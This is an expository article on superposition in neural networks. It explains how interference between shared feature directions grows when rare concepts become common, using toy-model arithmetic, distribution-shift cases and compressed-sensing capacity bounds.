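# What happens to neural networks that rely on sparse features when rare concepts become common

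## Sparse features, superposition and the ways their frequency can change

In superposition, a layer of a neural network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts share space. This depends on each input, such as a sentence or a photograph, containing very few of the concepts the network can represent, so that concepts sharing space seldom interfere with each other. Training fits the network's weights to data in which concepts appear at particular rates and in particular combinations. The weights usually stay fixed after training, but people then use the network on other inputs, such as a law firm's archive, clinical reports or a prompt written to break it, where a concept that was rare in training may be common.

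### Features as directions

For each input, a layer of a network computes a list of numbers, its activations. These form a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in that vector. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, extracted millions of features from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, including ones for San Francisco, lithium, immunology and function calls in program code. Other features are less tangible. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found representations of emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic, they had the model write short stories for each of 171 emotion words, then fed the stories back in and looked for the activation pattern that went with each word.

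What counts as a feature is less settled than these examples make it sound. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, on which much of the later work builds, consider three definitions and do not tie themselves to any. They are firmer about the format, which is that a feature corresponds to a direction in the activation space. If feature i has direction v_i and is active with value a_i, the activation vector is the sum

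h = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + … + a_n v_n

with a zero for every feature that the input lacks. This format suits networks because they consist mostly of linear maps, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction with one weighted sum. There are exceptions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, describe representations of days and months that lie on circles in a two-dimensional plane. Nearly all the theory assumes single directions anyway.

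A feature is sparse if it is zero on most inputs. For example, most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King (an example from Elhage and colleagues), and most positions in an image do not contain a dog's head. The density p of a feature is the probability that it is active on an input, and the active count k is the number of features active at once. The average active count is the sum of all the features' densities. In practice, densities are very uneven. Word frequencies in natural language, for instance, follow a power law, with a few very common words and many rare ones (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*).

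### Why sharing dimensions pays

A space of m dimensions has room for at most m directions at right angles to one another. If the angles only have to be close to right angles, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with m. However, features whose directions overlap interfere with each other, so when one is active, the other appears slightly active too.

Large language models benefit from superposition despite that drawback because they have to represent more than fifty thousand tokens (words and pieces of words), and any number of more abstract concepts, in a few thousand dimensions at most. Liu and colleagues found strong superposition in all four families of open models they examined. Shi and colleagues point out that this measurement treats tokens as the features and is taken at the model's output layer, so it doesn't cover the middle layers.

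Shi and colleagues calculate the gain in the smallest possible case. Suppose a layer has one dimension and there are two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If the layer stores one feature and drops the other, it makes an error whenever the dropped feature is active, so the average squared error is p. The layer could instead store both in opposite directions, h = a_1 − a_2, and read a positive number as the first feature and a negative number as the second. This fails only when both are active, because they cancel and the readout misses both. That happens with probability p², so the average squared error is 2p². At a density of 1%, storing both reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002, a fiftyfold improvement. Storing both has the lower error until p reaches one half.

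The same arithmetic shows how much this trade-off depends on the inputs. The fraction of a feature's variance that this readout recovers is 1 − p/(1 − p), which is 0.99 at a density of 1%, 0.75 at 20%, and zero at 50%, with identical weights in all three cases. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) builds this dependence into its definition of superposition. Under that definition, features are in superposition if their directions overlap and some decoder can still recover each one to a given accuracy, on average over a given distribution of inputs. So the same directions can meet the definition on the training data but fail it on other data.

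### The toy model

To find out when training produces such an arrangement, Elhage and colleagues built a network small enough to inspect completely. Its input x is a list of n features whose identity is known because the experimenters made them up. Each feature is zero with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Its density is therefore 1 − S. The network squeezes the n features into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct them:

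h = Wx

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction that stores feature i, and the transpose Wᵀ reads the feature back along that direction. The vector b holds one constant, called a bias, for each feature, and the ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the squared difference between x and x', weighted by each feature's importance.

Without the ReLU, superposition does not appear. The network keeps the m most important features, where m is its number of dimensions, and drops the rest, however sparse they are. With the ReLU, the outcome depends on sparsity. In one experiment with five features and two dimensions, the network treated dense features as the linear network did, storing two at right angles and dropping three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At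 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

The ReLU makes this possible by removing negative interference. If one feature is active and another points more than 90 degrees away from it, the second feature's readout is negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero, the correct value. Removing positive interference also requires a negative bias. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature adds about 0.3 of its value to the readouts on either side. The bias subtracts a fixed amount from each readout before the ReLU acts, which pushes small interference below zero. It also subtracts that amount from the readouts of active features, and the trained networks compensate with slightly longer direction vectors.

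The bias is a fixed margin whose size depends on the interference between features during training. Elhage and colleagues split the loss by the number of active features and show that, as sparsity rises, the terms for inputs with one active feature or none come to dominate. With 20 independent features at a density of 1%, fewer than 2% of inputs contain two or more active features, so these inputs have almost no effect on the directions the features are given. Elhage and colleagues warn that when features turn out less sparse than the arrangement allows for, several can interfere at once, and a single activation vector then has more than one plausible reading.

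### Reading a feature from the mixture

A linear readout estimates a feature by projecting the activation vector onto one direction. For directions of length one, the readout of feature j is

v_j · h = a_j + Σ a_i (v_j · v_i)

where the sum runs over the other active features. The first term is the feature's own value. The rest is interference, and each active feature adds to it in proportion to its own value and to its overlap with v_j.

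Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, are enough to show the range of outcomes. Any two of them have an overlap of −½. The table gives the readouts for a few inputs, with the bias set to zero.

| Values of features A, B, C | Readouts before the ReLU | Readouts after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
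| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The decoder recovers a single active feature exactly. It recovers two equally strong features at half strength, which may be enough if a later layer uses only their presence. A weak feature active alongside a strong one disappears from the output. When all three features are equally active, their arrows cancel and h is zero, as it is for an empty input, so no decoder could distinguish the two cases.

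Interference can also help. Prieto and colleagues trained a network of the same type on real text, using the presence or absence of the 10,000 most frequent words as features. The network gave overlapping directions to words that tend to appear together, so "December" added to the readout of "Christmas" when both were present. Prieto and colleagues note that if the correlations in new data differ from those in training, the interference no longer lines up properly with the signal.

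Researchers don't have a list of a real network's features, so they use two tools to look for them. One is a linear probe, which tests for a property chosen in advance. The researcher picks a layer, records its activations on many inputs, and trains a linear classifier to predict the property from them (*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, 2026). A low score does not prove that the feature is missing. In the two-feature example above, the best linear readout never recovers more than half of the variance, at any density, while a readout with a ReLU recovers nearly all of it when the features are rare. Barin Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) write in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that people routinely confuse the claim that a network stores concepts linearly with the claim that a linear map can recover them.

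A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of learned directions, with only a few in use on any input. Training it requires no list of properties to look for. The directions form its dictionary, and their coefficients, called latents, serve as estimates of the model's features. Not all latents are sparse. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examines latents that are active more than 10% of the time. Researchers fit the weights of both sparse autoencoders and probes to a collection of text and then freeze them, so a change in the input statistics can disrupt these tools as well as the model.

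### Three kinds of shift

"The features became more common" can mean several things, and the readout equation treats them differently.

In a single-concept shift, one formerly rare feature becomes common while the number of features active at once hardly changes. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a latent that responds to legal terms and conditions in software licences. It would rarely fire in ordinary text, but it would fire in every file of a legal archive where each file carries a licence notice. The interference on a given input depends on which features are active there, regardless of how common such inputs are. A licence notice produces the same activations in the archive as it did in training, so no single input need be harder to read than before.

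Average error can still increase. Suppose that in the two-feature layer one feature rises from a density of 1% to 50% and the other stays at 1%. The layer could never handle inputs with both features correctly, but these inputs go from one in 10,000 to one in 200, and the layer now misses the rarer feature half the times it occurs. A network trained on the new data would have arranged its feature directions differently, but frozen weights cannot adjust. When Elhage and colleagues retrained their pentagon with one feature denser than the rest, the other directions moved away from it.

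A combination shift changes which features occur together without changing how often each one occurs. For example, an essay might explain immunology through medieval church music, two familiar topics that are rarely paired. Barin Pacela and colleagues study a controlled version in which the training data contain concept 1 with concept 2 and concept 2 with concept 3, and the test data contain concept 1 with concept 3. The number of active features can stay the same, but their directions may well overlap more, because training puts overlap where it does no harm on the training data. In the toy models, features that always occurred together tended to get directions at right angles, and features that never occurred together tended to get opposite ones. An unusual pairing can therefore activate the features that interfere most with each other.

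In a density shift, many features become more frequent and the typical number of active features rises. In a clinical abstract, for example, every sentence might contain a gene, a drug, a dose and two abbreviations. Each extra active feature adds a term to the sum in the readout equation, and a bias large enough to offset the interference from one feature may not offset the interference from six. If the density of those 20 independent features rises from 1% to 20%, the share of inputs with two or more active features rises from under 2% to about 93%. How fast the interference grows depends on whether the extra terms tend to cancel or add up.

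Real changes of domain mix all three. A legal archive has more licence notices, more legal vocabulary per sentence, and some pairings that general text lacks. If a model does badly on the archive, the geometry of shared dimensions is only one possible cause, since the model may have seen too little law to learn it. Poor performance on unfamiliar data is an old and widely studied problem in machine learning. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) points out that modern language models still have trouble with ordinary shifts such as long documents and conversations of many turns, and that probes on their activations struggle there too. The narrower question for superposition is whether a network that did learn a concept, and whose weights have not changed since, fails because the statistics those weights were fitted to have changed.

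## How interference grows when more features are active

A network with frozen weights gives the same output for a given input however often that input occurs, so a change in feature frequencies can raise its average error only by changing the mix of inputs. In the toy model, one formula describes this effect, and most of what follows comes from putting numbers into it.

### The loss, sorted by active count

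Suppose that n features are independent and all have density p. The number of active features on an input then follows a binomial distribution, and the average loss is

L(p) = Σ C(n,k) p^k (1−p)^(n−k) L_k

The sum runs over k from 0 to n, C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n, and L_k is the average loss on inputs with exactly k active features. Elhage and colleagues apply this split to training. It is just as useful after training, because L_k depends on the weights and on how strongly features activate, but not on p. If the density changes and the weights don't, only the binomial factors multiplying each L_k change.

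For 20 features, these factors give the following shares of inputs.

| Active features | Density 1% | Density 5% | Density 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.8% | 35.8% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 16.5% | 37.7% | 5.8% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 18.9% | 13.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 6.0% | 20.5% |
| 4 or more | 0.004% | 1.6% | 58.9% |

At a density of 1%, about four training inputs in 100,000 have four or more active features, so L_4 and the later terms could be very large and barely affect the training loss. At a density of 20%, most training inputs have four or more active features.

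Retraining at 20% would change the L_k themselves, probably by accepting a larger L_1 in return for smaller later terms. The loss would still be higher than it was at 1%, because a layer of the same width must represent more active features on each input. The rise in loss after a density shift therefore has two parts. One would remain even after retraining, and the other comes from freezing weights that were fitted to the old density. The size of the second part varies a great deal from case to case.

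### Two features in one dimension

The easiest case is the earlier layer that stores two binary features in opposite directions (an antipodal pair), h = a_1 − a_2. It reconstructs every input except [1,1], so L_0 and L_1 are zero, L_2 is 2, and the formula gives the same average loss as before, 2p².

When a feature appears, the layer misses it if the other feature is also present. If the features are independent, this happens with probability p, the density, so the layer misses 1% of a feature's appearances when p is 1% and 30% when p is 30%. The average loss rises much faster, from 0.0002 to 0.18, because each feature appears 30 times as often and the layer misses 30 times as large a share of those appearances. The damage is milder with graded values. When both features are active, each readout is too low by the smaller of the two values, so a strong feature loses little of its value when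 the other is weak.

Retraining would remove only part of this loss. A hidden value of zero can mean that both features are absent or that both are present. At a density of 30%, both are present in about 16% of these cases. The frozen layer outputs zero for both features at h = 0, but a retrained layer could shorten its vectors and raise its biases so that both readouts give 0.16. That lowers the loss from 0.18 to about 0.15. Giving the whole dimension to one feature and always guessing the average for the other would give a loss of 0.21. Freezing therefore accounts for only about a sixth of the frozen layer's loss at this density, and the rest comes from having one dimension for two features. At a density of 50%, freezing accounts for half the loss, since retraining lowers it from 0.5 to 0.25.

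The pair also shows two kinds of interference. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a study of neurons in the Pythia language models, distinguishes them in an appendix. In alternating interference, only one feature is present, and the network has to read the other as absent. In simultaneous interference, both are present, and the network has to recognise both without mistaking them for one feature at a different strength.

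Alternating interference, where feature B is active and feature A is not, is fairly easy to remove because a threshold can separate low readouts from high ones. Simultaneous interference, where both features are active, is harder to remove. If their directions overlap positively, the readout along A's direction is low when only B is active, medium when only A is active, and high when both are. The network has to map the medium and high readouts to the same output and the low one to a different output, which a ReLU-like function does poorly.

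If two independent features are each active with probability p, exactly one is active (an alternating input) with probability 2p(1−p), which is nearly proportional to p when p is small. Both are active (a simultaneous input) with probability p². If p rises from 1% to 20%, alternating inputs become about 16 times as common and simultaneous inputs 400 times. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the benefit of representing a feature is also proportional to p, so the quadratic term mostly determines whether superposition is worthwhile. A network trained on sparse data can end up with an arrangement that handles alternating interference well but simultaneous interference badly, with very little increase in its training loss.

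Some features don't interfere with each other because they are never active at the same position in a text. For example, no position can complete both "social security" and "prime factors". Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in early layers that respond to many unrelated phrases of this kind, and the summed activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else they tested. Even if "social security" appeared in every paragraph, as it could in a benefits office's archive, it wouldn't collide with other phrases at the same position. Properties such as being in French or being Python code hold across whole passages, so they can be active alongside many other features. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed to be dedicated to single properties of this kind, mostly in the middle layers.

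### Thousands of small overlaps

A real layer has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and each feature can overlap slightly with thousands of others. The usual simple model represents features as random unit vectors in d dimensions (the toy model's m). The overlap between two of them averages zero, since positive and negative values are equally likely. Its variance is 1/d, because a unit vector's squared components add up to 1 and, by symmetry, each averages 1/d. The typical size of the overlap is therefore 1/√d, or about 0.03 in 1,000 dimensions.

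If k features are active, each with value 1, the readout of an inactive feature is a sum of k such overlaps. The variances add up to k/d, so the interference has a standard deviation of

√(k/d)

Interference grows with the square root of k, the number of active features, because positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. If all the overlaps had the same sign, the total would be about k/√d, where d is the number of dimensions, and someone choosing inputs deliberately can try to get close to that. When activations are unequal, the k under the square root is multiplied by the average squared activation, so a few strong features can interfere as much as many weak ones.

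Most of the damage from interference comes from the tail of its distribution, even though interference grows only as the square root of the number of active features. For a layer with 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 features, the table gives the expected number of mistakes on one input with k active features, where a feature counts as present when its readout exceeds 0.5.

| k | Density | Standard deviation of interference | False activations | Missed features |
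|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.003 | under 0.000001 |
| 20 | 0.2% | 0.14 | 2 | 0.003 |
| 40 | 0.4% | 0.20 | 62 | 0.2 |
| 80 | 0.8% | 0.28 | 380 | 3 |

Going from 10 active features to 40 only doubles the interference, but the threshold is then 2.5 standard deviations away instead of 5, and the expected number of false activations rises about 20,000-fold. With 40 active features, a feature that reads as present is actually present less than 40% of the time. The features are still sparse by ordinary standards, since each is absent from 99.6% of inputs.

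These numbers depend on several assumptions: the directions are random, the choice of active features is independent of how those directions overlap, the readout is a single projection followed by a threshold, and the interference is normally distributed. Such a readout can't compare competing explanations of the same activation vector. Normality is a safe assumption here. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact distribution for directions with random normal components. For a given activation vector length, the readouts of the inactive features are exactly normal and independent of one another. Averaging over the possible lengths raises the figure for k = 10 by about 15% and hardly affects the others.

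The table also covers only inputs with exactly k active features, but the number varies in real data. If 10,000 independent features each have a density of 0.1%, an input has 10 active features on average, but about 8% of inputs have 15 or more, and those produce about three quarters of the false activations. Averaged over all inputs, the expected number of false activations per input is about 0.06, twenty times the figure for exactly ten active features. Raising the density to 0.4% increases it to about 66, roughly a thousandfold rise, though much smaller than the table implies. As in the loss formula, the shift gives more weight to overloaded inputs, which were present but rare in the original data and are now normal.

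Unlike in the antipodal pair, most of this damage comes from freezing the network. At k = 40, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 without changing any directions reduces the false activations from 62 to about 2, but the layer then misses between 2 and 3 of the 40 features that are present. A network trained at the higher density would learn a more negative bias, which has the same effect as raising the threshold. At k = 10, a more negative bias would help little because a threshold of 0.5 already produces almost no errors.

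For a single pair of features, alternating interference is easier to handle than simultaneous interference because a threshold easily removes it. But when 40 features are active, each of the 9,960 inactive features receives 40 small contributions, and some of the sums exceed the threshold. False activations then far outnumber missed features.

Later layers usually combine features, which is more error-prone than reading them one at a time. Li and colleagues study a layer that computes "A and B" for every pair of features by adding two readouts and comparing the sum with a threshold such as 1.5. If only A is present, the sum averages 1, and interference of 0.5 is enough to cause an error, as before. But the sum contains the interference from both readouts, and with k = 10 active features, about 100,000 pairs have one feature present. The expected number of false conjunctions is about 14, even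 though single readouts are almost always right at k = 10. At k = 20, this number rises to about 1,100. A network that needed only one pair in a thousand would make a thousandth as many errors. The errors come in bursts, because one absent feature with an unusually high readout can form false conjunctions with several present features. Li and colleagues show that a few very bad cases can therefore account for much of the expected count.

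Interference may already be high before rare features become common. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes a synthetic benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and an average of 34 active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that its features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google. If the benchmark's feature directions were random and its features equally strong, a readout with a threshold at half strength would give about 140 false activations alongside the 34 true ones. A network with this much overlap already needs higher thresholds, or help from correlations between features, to identify its active features in ordinary use.

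### What a retrained network would do

*Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) tested re-optimised weights directly by training the toy model from scratch with 10,000 features at many combinations of width and average active count. In narrow layers, the trained network leaves out many features, and its loss is roughly proportional to the active count because each appearance of an omitted feature adds a fixed amount of loss. In wide layers, the network represents every feature, interference causes most of the loss, and the loss grows with roughly the square of the active count. The paper's formula for wide layers gives about a thirteenfold increase in loss when the average active count goes from 10 to 40. This increase is for weights fitted to each density, so frozen weights can only do worse.

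Retraining also lets a network drop some features, which freezing rules out. In the toy models of *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), networks trained at a density of 2% or less represent every feature with negligible harm from interference, while those trained at 30% or more drop most of them. A network trained at 2% and then used at 30% still represents all its features, and all of them interfere. If some of them are unimportant to the task, a network trained for the new density would do better by ignoring them.

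### Where trained directions differ from random ones

Training partly determines which features overlap, so the random model can overestimate or underestimate interference. In toy networks it often overestimates it. Elhage and colleagues found that features tend to form small groups, such as pairs, triangles and tetrahedra, and that these groups are at right angles to each other. Features in different groups don't interfere, so many small contributions are less likely to add up. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proves for the toy model that once features have used up the available capacity, each one settles into a single subspace and interacts only with the other features there.

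Arranging features in antipodal pairs changes how errors grow. With 2,000 features in 1,000 dimensions and 40 active, this arrangement produces no false activations, and the layer misses an average of about 0.8 active features because their partners are active too. Random directions would produce about 12 false activations and 0.2 missed features. Pairing causes fewer errors in total, but when both members of a pair are active, both are erased completely. Its errors also grow steadily, roughly with the square of the active count, without the sudden rise shown in the table.

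Such tidy arrangements become less useful as more features share each dimension. Shi and colleagues give the minimum total squared overlap for n unit directions in d dimensions as n(n−d)/d. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the best possible arrangement has only 10% less squared overlap than a random one. At k = 40, a 10% reduction would bring the 62 false activations down to about 42. Positive and negative overlaps can also cancel without randomness. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) studies equiangular tight frames, in which every pair of directions has an overlap of the same size. Trained toy networks often resemble these highly regular arrangements. The paper proves that, with more than d + 1 directions, at most one direction has overlaps that are mostly of one sign.

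Measurements from large models depart in the other direction. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) examined 40 sets of directions, 24 from released sparse autoencoders and 16 from the weights of a hybrid language model. They compared the average squared interference under the best linear readout with the theoretical minimum. Random directions came within 0.05% of the minimum, while all 40 trained sets were 0.6% to 20% above it. In the example above, 20% more variance at k = 40 would raise the false activations from 62 to about 110.

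The excess arises because some features get much less room than others. Borobia and colleagues also trained autoencoders by the same recipe on a randomly initialised copy of one model, and the features of those autoencoders were spaced nearly as evenly as random directions. The unevenness therefore reflects what the model learned, at least in that one model. They also calculated a worst-case limit, the number of active features at which at least one feature is certain to be unrecoverable by any linear rule. Every trained set reached this limit with 4 to 40 fewer active features than random directions of the same shape. Because a single badly placed feature is enough to set the limit, it is a poor guide to typical inputs, but it matters if that feature becomes common.

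### When one rare feature becomes common

A feature's frequency in training affects how much room it gets. In the retrained pentagon, the other directions moved away from a feature that was denser than the rest. Elhage and colleagues also tried the reverse, with four features at a density of 5% and one sparser. The other four directions moved closer to the sparse feature's direction. When that feature was rare enough, the pentagon collapsed into two pairs of opposite directions, and the rare feature got no direction.

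Guo and colleagues found the same tendency with thousands of features whose frequencies follow a power law. Frequent features get more dimensions and receive less interference than rare ones. Rare features are the last to get a representation as the layer widens, and their biases are more negative. A more negative bias filters out more noise, but it also removes more of the feature's own weak activations. They worked this out for moderate differences in frequency, so the size of the effect under the extreme differences found in language is uncertain.

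When a single rare concept becomes common, it does more harm than the number of active features alone would suggest. If a feature has density p_j and each appearance causes an average error of e_j, the feature adds p_j × e_j to the average loss. Training allowed e_j to be large because p_j was small. If p_j becomes a hundred times larger and the weights stay frozen, e_j doesn't change, so the feature adds a hundred times more loss. Retraining would reduce e_j by giving the feature more room and leaving less for the others.

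Features can differ considerably in e_j. In the layer with 1,000 dimensions, a readout at k = 20 misses a feature on about one appearance in 7,000. If a feature has half the usual room, the variance of its interference doubles, and the readout misses it on about one appearance in 190. The network misses a feature with no direction every time, but interference doesn't cause those misses, because the network never represented the feature.

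When a feature becomes common, it also interferes more often with other features. Suppose five features are arranged in a regular pentagon, numbered 1 to 5 in order, and feature 3 becomes common. Features 1 and 3 are 144 degrees apart. When both are active with value 1 and the biases are zero, each has a readout of only 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them and is absent, has a readout of 0.62. The same happens when features 3 and 5 are active together, except that the false readout is for feature 4. If feature 3 goes from 5% of inputs to 50%, these errors affect half of all appearances of features 1 and 5, up from one in twenty. Features 2 and 4 are still recognisable when active with feature 3, although their readouts are about 30% too high. Feature 3 is no more likely than before to be misread on any one appearance, so the error rate rises most for features 1 and 5, even though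 their own frequency has not changed.

In a wide layer with random directions, a single common feature does much less damage. If one concept becomes present on every input, it adds one to the active count, which at k = 40 raises the expected false activations from 62 to about 67. It also shifts each other feature's readout by the same amount every time, slightly up if their directions partly align and slightly down if they partly oppose. Retraining could remove this constant error completely by adjusting one bias per feature, but if the biases are frozen, the error remains.

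## How many active features a representation can carry

The false activations counted so far came from a readout that projects onto one direction at a time and applies a threshold. A decoder that compares whole combinations of features that could explain the activation vector can recover many more active features. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that took shape around 2006, addresses how many more.

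### Recovering a sparse list from a few numbers

Compressed sensing is the study of how few measurements are enough to reconstruct a signal whose entries are mostly zero. Recovering feature values from a layer in superposition is the same problem. The signal is a list a of n feature values, of which at most k are nonzero (a k-sparse list). The measurements are the d numbers in h = Wa, where the columns of W are the feature directions. Since d is smaller than n, infinitely many lists produce the same h, but often only one of them is sparse.

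With a million features and 100 active, there are about 10^442 possible active sets, which is too many to try. A method called basis pursuit instead picks the list with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that reproduce h exactly. A computer can find that list efficiently.

Choosing the non-negative list with the smallest sum improves on the ReLU readout for the three directions at 120 degrees. When A and B were both active with value 1, the ReLU readout returned 0.5 for each. The non-negative lists that reproduce this h are (1+t, 1+t, t) for t ≥ 0. The sum is smallest at t = 0, which gives the right answer, (1, 1, 0). The same method recovers both features when A is strong and B is weak, a case where the ReLU readout lost B. It still fails when all three are equally active, as any decoder must.

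With suitable directions, basis pursuit exactly recovers every k-sparse list when d is on the order of k log(n/k). Random directions are suitable with high probability.

Recovery fails abruptly once too many features are active. David Donoho and Jared Tanner worked out where this happens for random directions. When features are very sparse, the limit on the number of active features is roughly k = d / (2 log(n/d)), where n is the total number of features, d is the number of dimensions, and the logarithm is natural. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the limit is about 370. Basis pursuit almost always returns the exact list of active features when 300 are active, and almost never does when 450 are. A density shift that raises the active count by half can therefore take a layer from perfect recovery to almost certain failure with little warning.

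### What the directions must satisfy

The simplest measure of a set of directions is its mutual coherence μ, the largest absolute overlap between any two of them. If k features are active with value 1, the interference on any readout is at most kμ. A threshold of 0.5 therefore classifies every feature correctly when kμ < 0.5. Basis pursuit is also guaranteed to recover the features when k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

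Coherence is easy to compute, but the guarantee it gives is very cautious. With far more features than dimensions, μ cannot be much smaller than 1/√d, so in 4,096 dimensions the guarantee covers at most 32 active features. For a million random directions, the largest overlap is about 0.11 and the guarantee covers only about four active features, although basis pursuit typically recovers 370. The bound is so low because it covers the worst case, in which every overlap is as large as the largest one and they all add up.

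The restricted isometry property looks at whole groups of directions instead of pairs. W has this property at order s, with a constant δ between 0 and 1, if

(1 − δ)‖a‖² ≤ ‖Wa‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖a‖²

for every list a with at most s nonzero entries, where ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared entries. In other words, W roughly preserves the length of sparse lists. Barin Pacela and colleagues explain why the order that matters is 2k. Two different k-sparse lists differ in at most 2k places. If W cannot shrink any such difference to zero, the two lists cannot produce the same activations. With a small enough δ, basis pursuit also finds the right one.

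The three directions in the plane fail this test at order 3 because they sum to zero, even though they are as far apart as three directions in a plane can be. So a set of directions can fail even when every pair is well spaced. There is no known efficient way to check restricted isometry for a large set of directions, so it is hard to say whether a trained network has it.

### The price of reading features with weighted sums

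Basis pursuit solves a new optimisation problem for every input, whereas a neuron or a linear probe computes one weighted sum. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) worked out how many dimensions a representation needs when features are read out linearly. They give each feature its own probe vector and require its readout to be within ε of the feature's true value, for every k-sparse list of values between −1 and 1. They prove that on the order of k² log n dimensions are enough, and that at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(n/k) are necessary.

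The upper bound follows from coherence. If every overlap is below ε/k, then k of them add up to less than ε. Random directions have overlaps this small once d is on the order of (k/ε)² log n.

The lower bound is harder to prove because the probe for a feature need not point along that feature's own direction. Suppose one probe overlaps by more than ε/k with 2k other features. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign, so activating those k features pushes the readout beyond ε even though the probe's own feature is absent. Each probe must therefore have fewer than 2k overlaps of that size. The overlaps between all probes and features form an n-by-n matrix whose diagonal entries are close to 1 and whose other entries are almost all below ε/k. Because the probes and features are vectors with d entries, the matrix has rank at most d. Noga Alon proved that a matrix with ones on the diagonal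 and entries below η elsewhere has rank at least on the order of log n / (η² log(1/η)). Setting η to ε/k makes the lower bound on d grow almost quadratically in k. Garg and colleagues handle the few larger overlaps with Turán's theorem, a result about the number of edges in a graph.

With all constants set to one and a million features, the two formulas give these numbers of dimensions:

| Active features k | Nonlinear recovery, k log(n/k) | Linear readout, (k²/log k) log(n/k) |
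|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 6,300 |
| 100 | 920 | 20,000 |
| 200 | 1,700 | 64,000 |
| 400 | 3,100 | 209,000 |

Going from 100 active features to 200 multiplies the number of dimensions needed for nonlinear recovery by about 1.9 and the number needed for linear readout by 3.2. Barin Pacela and colleagues note that, with 100 active features, a typical transformer's 4,096 dimensions are plenty for nonlinear recovery but far too few for linear readout.

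These figures illustrate how the requirements grow, but they are not reliable estimates of capacity. The constants in the linear bound are unknown, and for random directions Donoho and Tanner's analysis puts the basis pursuit threshold for k = 100 at about 1,300 dimensions rather than 920. The proof of the linear lower bound also requires ε to be larger than about 2.2 k^1.5/√n. With 100 active features out of a million, the tolerated error must therefore exceed 2.2, more than twice the largest value a feature can take. For the same number of active features, the proof covers errors below one half only when there are more than 20 million features in total.

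Garg and colleagues also show that adding a bias and a ReLU to each probe does not change the growth rate. This is consistent with the two-feature layer, where a ReLU had a far smaller average error than any linear readout but still failed when both features were active. The theorem requires success on every active set, so a small average error is not enough.

### Random, arbitrary and hostile active sets

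Much of the quadratic cost comes from that requirement. If the active set is random and unrelated to the directions, overlaps partly cancel and interference grows only as √(k/d). The number of dimensions needed is then roughly proportional to k, even for a linear readout followed by a threshold. For single features, the formula of Li and colleagues becomes

d ≈ k (√(2 log k) + √(2 log(n − k)))²

with the best choice of threshold. For a million features it gives about 6,900 dimensions at k = 100 and 14,500 at k = 200. At that width, the layer classifies all million features correctly on almost every input. Basis pursuit needs about a fifth as many dimensions.

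Li and colleagues study a harder task, computing "A and B" for every pair of features. At k = 100, this takes about 20,600 dimensions, three times as many as for single features.

An attacker who knows the feature directions can cause a false activation with only a few active features. In the earlier layer with 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 features, ten random active features almost never caused one. But if the attacker picks an absent feature and activates the ten others that overlap with it most, their contributions add up to about 1.06, so the absent feature reads as slightly more than fully present. Five well-chosen features are enough to cross the threshold of 0.5.

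A guarantee that holds for every set of k active features also holds when an attacker chooses the set, but it doesn't cover inputs that activate more than k features. Ordinary changes of domain fall somewhere between the random and the hostile case. For example, the vocabulary of a legal archive isn't chosen to confuse a model, but the features it activates aren't a random sample either.

### Which limit applies to a network

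For random active sets, a million features and 4,096 dimensions, the limits are about 370 active features for basis pursuit, 60 for thresholded readouts of single features, and 25 for a layer that computes every pair. A single network layer takes weighted sums and applies a nonlinearity, so it is restricted to the lower figures. Several layers might do better. Standard algorithms for sparse recovery repeatedly compare h with the activations that the current estimate would produce, project the difference onto the feature directions, update the estimate and set small values to zero. Each repetition closely resembles a network layer, and researchers have built networks by unrolling these steps. However, such an algorithm keeps an estimate for each of the n features, and a layer in superposition has fewer than n neurons, so it would have to remove interference between features while they remain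 compressed.

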